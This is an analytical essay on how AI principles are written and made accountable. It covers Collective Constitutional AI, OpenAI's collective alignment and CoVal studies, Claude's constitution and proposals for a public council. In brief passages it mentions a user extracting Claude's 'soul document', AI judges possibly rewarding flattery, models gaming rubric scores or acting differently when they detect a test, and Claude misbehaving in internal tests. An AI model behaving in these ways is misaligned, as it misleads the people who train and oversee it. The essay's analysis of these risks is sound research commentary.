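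| Adopting | The researchers, for an experimental model | OpenAI's internal review | Anthropic |

### A thousand Americans propose rules

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked the public to write principles for a chatbot. They recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population by age, gender, income and region. They screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They collected no names and gave each participant a random ID. The invitation was "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023).

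Participants used Polis, an open-source platform on which people vote on short statements. Someone might see "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" and click to agree, disagree or pass. In this version, participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add their own for others to vote on. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The paper gives the average as 34, which is the number of votes per submitted statement.)

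The researchers did not simply keep the most popular statements. Polis sorts people into groups that vote alike, and here it found two. The score for a statement s was the estimated share of group A that agreed with it, multiplied by the share of group B:

$$\text{score}(s) = P(\text{agree} \mid A, s) \times P(\text{agree} \mid B, s)$$

Suppose group A has 800 members and group B has 200. If 95% of A and 40% of B like a statement, 84% of all participants support it, but its score is 0.38. If 84% of each group likes it, overall support is the same, but the score is 0.71. The rule stops a large group from outvoting a small one, provided the software has identified the small one as a group. A religious minority whose members vote like everyone else on most statements gets no protection on the few statements that matter to it.

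The final cut-off was 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% support. Huang and colleagues set the cut-off by working down the list of public statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution.

That cut-off was less precise than its three decimal places suggest. If the votes were spread evenly, each statement that survived moderation received about 139 votes, or 70 from each of two equal groups. A score near the cut-off would then have a margin of error of about ±0.10. The cut-off was also close to the median score of 0.70, so chance probably determined whether some statements scored above or below it.

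### Voting without discussion

Polis users cannot reply to one another. A participant who wondered what "prioritize" meant in "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities" could pass or submit a rival statement, but could not ask. Participants also got no balanced briefing, did not question experts, and heard no reasons for or against a statement. Polis therefore lacks most of what "deliberation" means in a deliberative poll, although Huang and colleagues call it a platform for online deliberation.

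On Polis, no confident speaker can dominate, and votes are private, so nobody has to defend an unpopular one. Participants can also put their own questions to the group, which raters of chatbot answers can't do.

Participants mostly agreed with each other. The researchers scored how divisive each statement was from 0 (everyone voted the same way) to 1 (an even split). The median was 0.25, or a vote of about 87% to 13% if nobody passed. Huang and colleagues took this as a sign that people share common ground on how chatbots should behave, and hoped that public participation might transcend partisan divides.

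People easily agree on general statements. Almost everybody wants a chatbot to be unbiased, but some think an unbiased answer about vaccines gives sceptics equal space, and others think it reports the scientific consensus. The researchers acknowledge that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it. They suggest showing participants examples of a model's behaviour and letting them deliberate, which Meta's forums on AI were already doing.

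Without discussion or a repeat vote, it is also hard to know how many of the votes were non-attitudes. A developer that used Polis could ask participants to vote again on ten of the statements a few weeks later.

### What the editors changed

After moderation, 275 of the 1,127 statements remained. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and hateful remarks, along with proposals that couldn't be implemented through a constitution, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". They rewrote unclear statements when they could. Two people then split the popular statements into distinct ideas, and three people merged the ones that overlapped, resolving disagreements by consensus.

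Constitutional training needs instructions for comparing two answers, so the last edit changed "AI should be respectful" to "Choose the response that is most respectful". Participants had voted only on the original wording, which an answer can satisfy by being respectful enough. Under the new wording, an AI judge must always choose the more respectful answer, however respectful the other one is, and could end up rewarding deference or flattery.

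This ordinary editing problem affects every method that turns public opinion into training material. Accountability does the most good when it applies to the editors, because a handful of them could change what a rule meant without any voter noticing. The voters had little individual power and needed protection. Huang and colleagues handled this well by signing the paper, describing their choices, and publishing the anonymised votes with the code, so a critic can check the editing without learning who voted for what.

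They did not weight the principles by importance or say what should happen when two conflict, leaving that to the model. They wrote that, in practice, those trade-offs need much more human input.

### Two constitutions compared

The public's constitution shared roughly half its concepts with Anthropic's. Anthropic's drew on existing documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while the public's principles seemed mostly to be people's own ideas. The public's principles put more emphasis on objectivity and on being accessible, including to people with disabilities. Over half of them encouraged good qualities, while Anthropic's constitution had more principles about what the model should avoid.

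To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers trained two models that were identical except for the constitution. The models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. On a test of whether a model fills gaps in a question with stereotypes, the model trained on the public's principles was less biased in all nine categories, including age, religion and disability.

In 500 comparisons, human raters found the two models about equally helpful. On harmlessness, the model trained on Anthropic's principles had an only just statistically significant lead, which implies that raters would prefer it about 53% of the time.

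The researchers also wrote prompts to bring out the differences between the models. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained at length why scientists think it was real, and the other model declined to answer. On political opinion questions, however, the public's model seems to have refused more often, probably because its principles stressed impartiality. As a result, its answers resembled those of every American political group two or three percentage points less than the other model's did.

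The experiment shows that changing the principles can change the model, but it can't show that anonymity improved the principles, because the two lists differed in length, style and sources as well as authorship. To isolate the effect of anonymity, researchers would need a second group from the same population whose members proposed and voted on principles under their own names.

### OpenAI asks about answers instead of rules

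People tend to agree easily with abstract rules, so OpenAI asked about particular answers. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States, each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices, in their native language if they preferred. All participants had to be able to read English, which limits how well they could represent the other 18 countries.

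The participants never read the Model Spec. To compare their views with it, OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, rank the same answers according to the Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about the limits of acceptable speech, including political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

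Political and sexual content are also among the subjects on which raters seem most likely to misreport their views. If participants gave the answers they thought respectable, the true gaps could be larger or smaller than the survey found. OpenAI could check for this by varying what it tells participants about who will see their rankings.

The 80% figure also depends on the model that did the ranking. OpenAI notes that a sentence such as "The model should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum" can be read in many ways. The ranking model had already been trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced its reading. Some of its agreement with the public may therefore come from that earlier training rather than the Spec. Having the same model rank the answers without the Spec would give a baseline.

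OpenAI then tried two ways of turning disagreements into new rules. In one, a researcher read the participants' responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether people's written reasons supported them. In the other, a model looked for patterns, proposed changes and tested whether each one brought the rankings closer to the public's. In one conversation, the researcher noticed that participants would want the model to pick up on an indirect sign of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this, but the manual method wouldn't work for a million people because a researcher couldn't read all their reasons.

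OpenAI then reviewed all the proposals internally. It adopted some, deferred others, and set aside the rest on principle or because they were impractical. Some proposals only clarified wording where participants already agreed with the underlying rule. OpenAI said it was less likely to accept changes to its highest-level rules. It explained its caution by saying that reviewers had to consider whether a permissive rule might allow mass manipulation, which nobody can see from a single conversation, and that participants had judged erotica without being asked to weigh children's safety or the risk of users becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

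OpenAI concluded that more consequential changes needed more deliberation and expert input. That fairly describes the survey's limits, but the company had chosen a method in which the public answered alone, and then gave the lack of discussion as a reason for going slowly. The staff did the deliberating, whereas in a deliberative poll the people who answer the questions also discuss them.

OpenAI also did not ask participants whether the proposed rules matched what they had meant. It lists this among the study's limitations, along with the concern that a process with many automated parts may not seem legitimate. A second, private vote on the wording would have been an easy remedy.

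### Collecting the reasons

In January, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released a second set of data from the same study in *CoVal*. After ranking the answers to a prompt, participants saw six criteria that an answer might meet. They rated each from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could also write and rate their own. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, the criteria included citing real trials and not hinting that poorer people are lazy. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

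Participants did not see the criteria that others had written. This kept their ideas independent, but it meant that only the person who wrote a criterion rated it. The data therefore don't show whether everyone would have welcomed a written-in criterion or whether it mattered only to its author.

The scoring rule weights a criterion by its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If sixteen people give a criterion an average of 4, its weight is 4 × 2 = 8, while a criterion invented and rated 10 by one person gets 10 × 1 = 10. One person can therefore outweigh sixteen with milder opinions without having to persuade anyone. Showing each new criterion to a few other participants, as Polis does with statements, would fix most of this problem without revealing any names.

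Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on new answers to 140 of the prompts, with 685 of the original participants and 297 new people recruited from 31 countries. When one answer scored higher than another on the criteria, an individual rater preferred it a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores matched about 75% of the comparisons in the group's combined ranking. No single score can predict everyone's preferences because people disagree, and averaging removes some of that disagreement. The individual results were similar for people who had never seen the criteria, so the scores didn't just reflect the original participants' habits.

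The researchers also made a shorter version, with up to four criteria for nearly every prompt that were meant to be compatible. Language models helped to merge and prune the criteria, and people reviewed the results. The shorter version predicted the rankings as well as the full one did. Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants, and one of their examples suggests that its criteria can still conflict. In that example, a parent asks for help talking to a child "about our beliefs on being gay". The criteria include staying neutral and avoiding personal opinions, but also affirming that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones.

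Many people hold both of those wishes, and a private questionnaire gives them no reason to notice the tension. In a discussion, somebody would probably ask what the chatbot should do if the parent's religion teaches otherwise. The participants might then choose between the criteria, write a better one, or split into camps. A developer would want to know about such a split before training a model to satisfy both criteria.

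OpenAI presents CoVal mainly as a diagnostic tool. A model trained directly on its scores could learn to write long answers that meet each criterion only superficially. But written criteria make results much easier to challenge than bare rankings do, because a critic who thinks a criterion is wrong can remove it and see whether the ranking of two models changes.

### Named authors

Anthropic staff wrote and signed Claude's constitution of January 2026, which Sibarium says is 84 pages long. No public vote has had the status that Askell and colleagues give this document, which they describe as the final authority on Anthropic's vision for Claude. They say all other guidance and training should be consistent with it.

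People began scrutinising the text before Anthropic published it. In late 2025, a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its own values, which became known as the "soul document". Amanda Askell soon confirmed that Anthropic had used it in training. In January 2026, Anthropic released a longer version that kept almost all of the earlier content, under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. Developers only partly control whether a constitution becomes public, because a model trained on one may reproduce it.

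Because the lead authors are known, people can question them. Valentine (2026), in *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, calls Askell the primary author and asks what people who will never read the document should know about it. Askell replied that it describes Claude's circumstances and priorities, which should help the model decide well in hard cases. Sibarium could look into the lead authors' published views on morality, which would have been impossible if the text had appeared under the company's name alone. At Yale, Carlsmith spoke on the record, which made him accountable for his power over the text, while audience members could stay private by keeping their questions out of the published recording.

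The consultation behind the document is harder to follow. When it announced the document, Anthropic said it had sought feedback from external experts and earlier versions of Claude, and hoped that an outside community would form to criticise such documents. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes talks in 2026 with scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, and says these "might inform" the constitution's content.

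In one of those conversations, scholars of character formation described how a mentor can act as an external conscience, so Anthropic experimented with giving Claude a tool that it could call during a task for a brief reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude misbehaved markedly less often in several internal tests, though Anthropic doesn't yet know whether the reminder itself helped or just the pause. The experiment is a good argument for talking to outsiders. But Anthropic didn't name the groups or identify any sentence in the constitution that they had changed, so a member of one of those traditions can't tell who spoke for it or whether Anthropic took their advice.

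Critics have responded to the invitation to comment. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, argues that the text is inaccessible to the public and that Anthropic should have written a version better suited to ordinary readers. Askell and colleagues had acknowledged that they put precision before accessibility because they were writing mainly for Claude. Shany's complaint still matters for accountability, because people need to understand a text before they can hold its authors to it.

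Lawfare asks whose ethics Claude's constitution expresses, and counts in it seven absolute prohibitions and at least fourteen values, such as privacy and the rule of law, that Claude must weigh against each other in no particular order. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, recommend anchoring the undefined ethical terms in human rights law. That would give outsiders a standard that Anthropic didn't write, and its earlier constitution borrowed from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. But the Declaration protects both privacy and free expression without settling every conflict between them, so somebody would still have to use judgement.

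### Who can change the text

Another Lawfare article asks whether the people who examine Claude's constitution will have any meaningful authority to amend it. At present they can only persuade. Supporters of a public council want to give some of that authority to people outside the company. Siu similarly calls for representative groups of users to help set the rules.

A council could combine the methods that worked best at each stage. A lottery would choose its members from among the people the model affects. Anyone could propose a rule under a verified pseudonym. The members would hear from the document's writers and critics, discuss the proposals, and vote by secret ballot on the exact wording used to train the model. The council would publish its reasons and vote totals. The company would then have to adopt each approved change or publish an explanation for refusing it, signed by a named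 executive.

The secret ballot needs justification here because council members would have far more power than raters, and legislators with comparable power usually vote in the open so that voters know whom to re-elect. Council members would be chosen by lot for a single term, so publishing their votes would expose them to pressure without giving the public any way to remove them. That pressure could be severe, because anyone who wanted to change a rule would need to win over only 11 members of a 21-person council, which makes bribery far more practical than it would be with 1,000 Polis users.

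The objections to the council's power are stronger than those to its voting method. A company might know about a danger that it can't safely describe to 21 strangers, so it would need some right of refusal, which it could abuse. The company also has an interest in what the briefing says. And a council drawn from one country can't speak for users in the rest of the world. Huang and colleagues avoided saying that their American sample represented even the will of the American public. National councils would probably disagree with one another on the same subjects where OpenAI's participants disagreed with its Spec. A company could let the model's defaults vary between countries on some of these subjects, but this would be dangerous where a government wants the chatbot to help it punish dissent.

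### The AI that applies the principles

However carefully people write a principle, an AI interprets it in each comparison. Claude ranks possible answers to help train later versions of Claude. An AI judge learned from human writing and human preferences, so it may have picked up the human habit of giving respectable answers when others are watching, even though it has no neighbours or job to worry about.

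In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 human biases, including social desirability bias. They wrote 1,000 tests for each bias, all set in management. They typically gave a model two versions of a decision that differed in the detail meant to trigger the bias, then scored the change in its answer from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. GPT-4o scored about 0.09 for social desirability, roughly equivalent to answering 5.5 instead of 5 on a seven-point scale. Social desirability had the 23rd-highest average score of the 30 biases.

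The models were much more inclined to follow a majority. In this test, a model chose between two opinions after learning which one most people held, then chose again with the majority reversed. GPT-4o scored 0.66 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.80, but Mistral Small scored 0.01. So if a developer had shown an AI judge how the public voted on a principle, the judge might have followed the majority or almost ignored it, depending on the model.

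These models are long out of date, and choosing a budget for a telecommunications company is very different from deciding which of two answers is kinder, so the low score for social desirability is weak evidence that today's judges are free of that bias. But in 2026, *Two Wrongs, No Right* found social desirability bias among AI annotators.

A developer can easily test whether its own judge chooses differently when told it has an audience. The developer would give the judge the same principles and pairs of answers twice, changing only one sentence to say either that the choices will be published under the model's name or that nobody will read them. Even a small effect would matter. If mentioning an audience changed 5% of the roughly 11,400 comparisons that each principle governed in Anthropic's 2022 experiment, and always favoured the more cautious answer, about 570 choices would shift in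 the same direction.

When tested with a sentence about an audience, a capable model may detect the test and behave consistently for that reason. Researchers could look for the same bias less directly by comparing the judge's choices on ordinary training data with those of people who answered privately.

Asking an AI to interpret rules that shape its successors is also circular. If the current Claude reads "respectful" as "deferential", its rankings could teach the next Claude to do the same, even though no voter or author would have chosen that meaning. People, preferably including some who proposed or voted on the principle, would need to audit a sample of the AI judge's decisions. The company has to answer for the judge's mistakes, because a model that can be replaced overnight can't be held accountable through criticism or dismissal.

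### How much accountability a sentence needs

The people who write principles have more individual influence than almost any rater. If Anthropic had spread its 182,831 comparisons about harm evenly over the public's 75 principles, each principle would have governed about 2,400 comparisons. The editor who changed "respectful" to "most respectful" would have affected all 2,400. A Polis user cast one of roughly 139 votes on a typical statement, so one careless vote had little effect. More votes would not have corrected the edit, because it was made after the voting. Editors are also few, and in the earlier calculation about public and private raters, publicity helped most in small groups.

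Still, accountability can make principles worse. Askell and colleagues give the example of a rule that would have Claude always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional subject. They worry that a model trained to follow this rule even when it doesn't serve the person would learn to care more about covering itself than about the person. An author who expects hostile press coverage has a motive to write that kind of rule. If a chatbot fails to recommend a therapist and something terrible happens, a journalist can point to the omission, but journalists are unlikely to write about the thousands of people who found the advice cold.

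Authors therefore need some privacy while they draft, for the reason Madison gave for closing the constitutional convention to the public. Reviewers who depend on AI companies for grants or jobs may also need to criticise a draft anonymously, provided somebody independent checks them for conflicts of interest. Accountability should begin when the text becomes final. From then on, the public needs to know who approved each rule, why they approved it and which objections they rejected.

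The editors had a good reason for the change, so only its effect on the model would have revealed the problem with "most respectful". Huang and colleagues compared two models trained on different constitutions. A developer could test a single disputed sentence the same way, by training one copy of a small model with the old wording and one with the new. The people who had voted on the original could then compare the two models' answers, without knowing which was which, and say privately whether the new wording still meant what they had agreed to.
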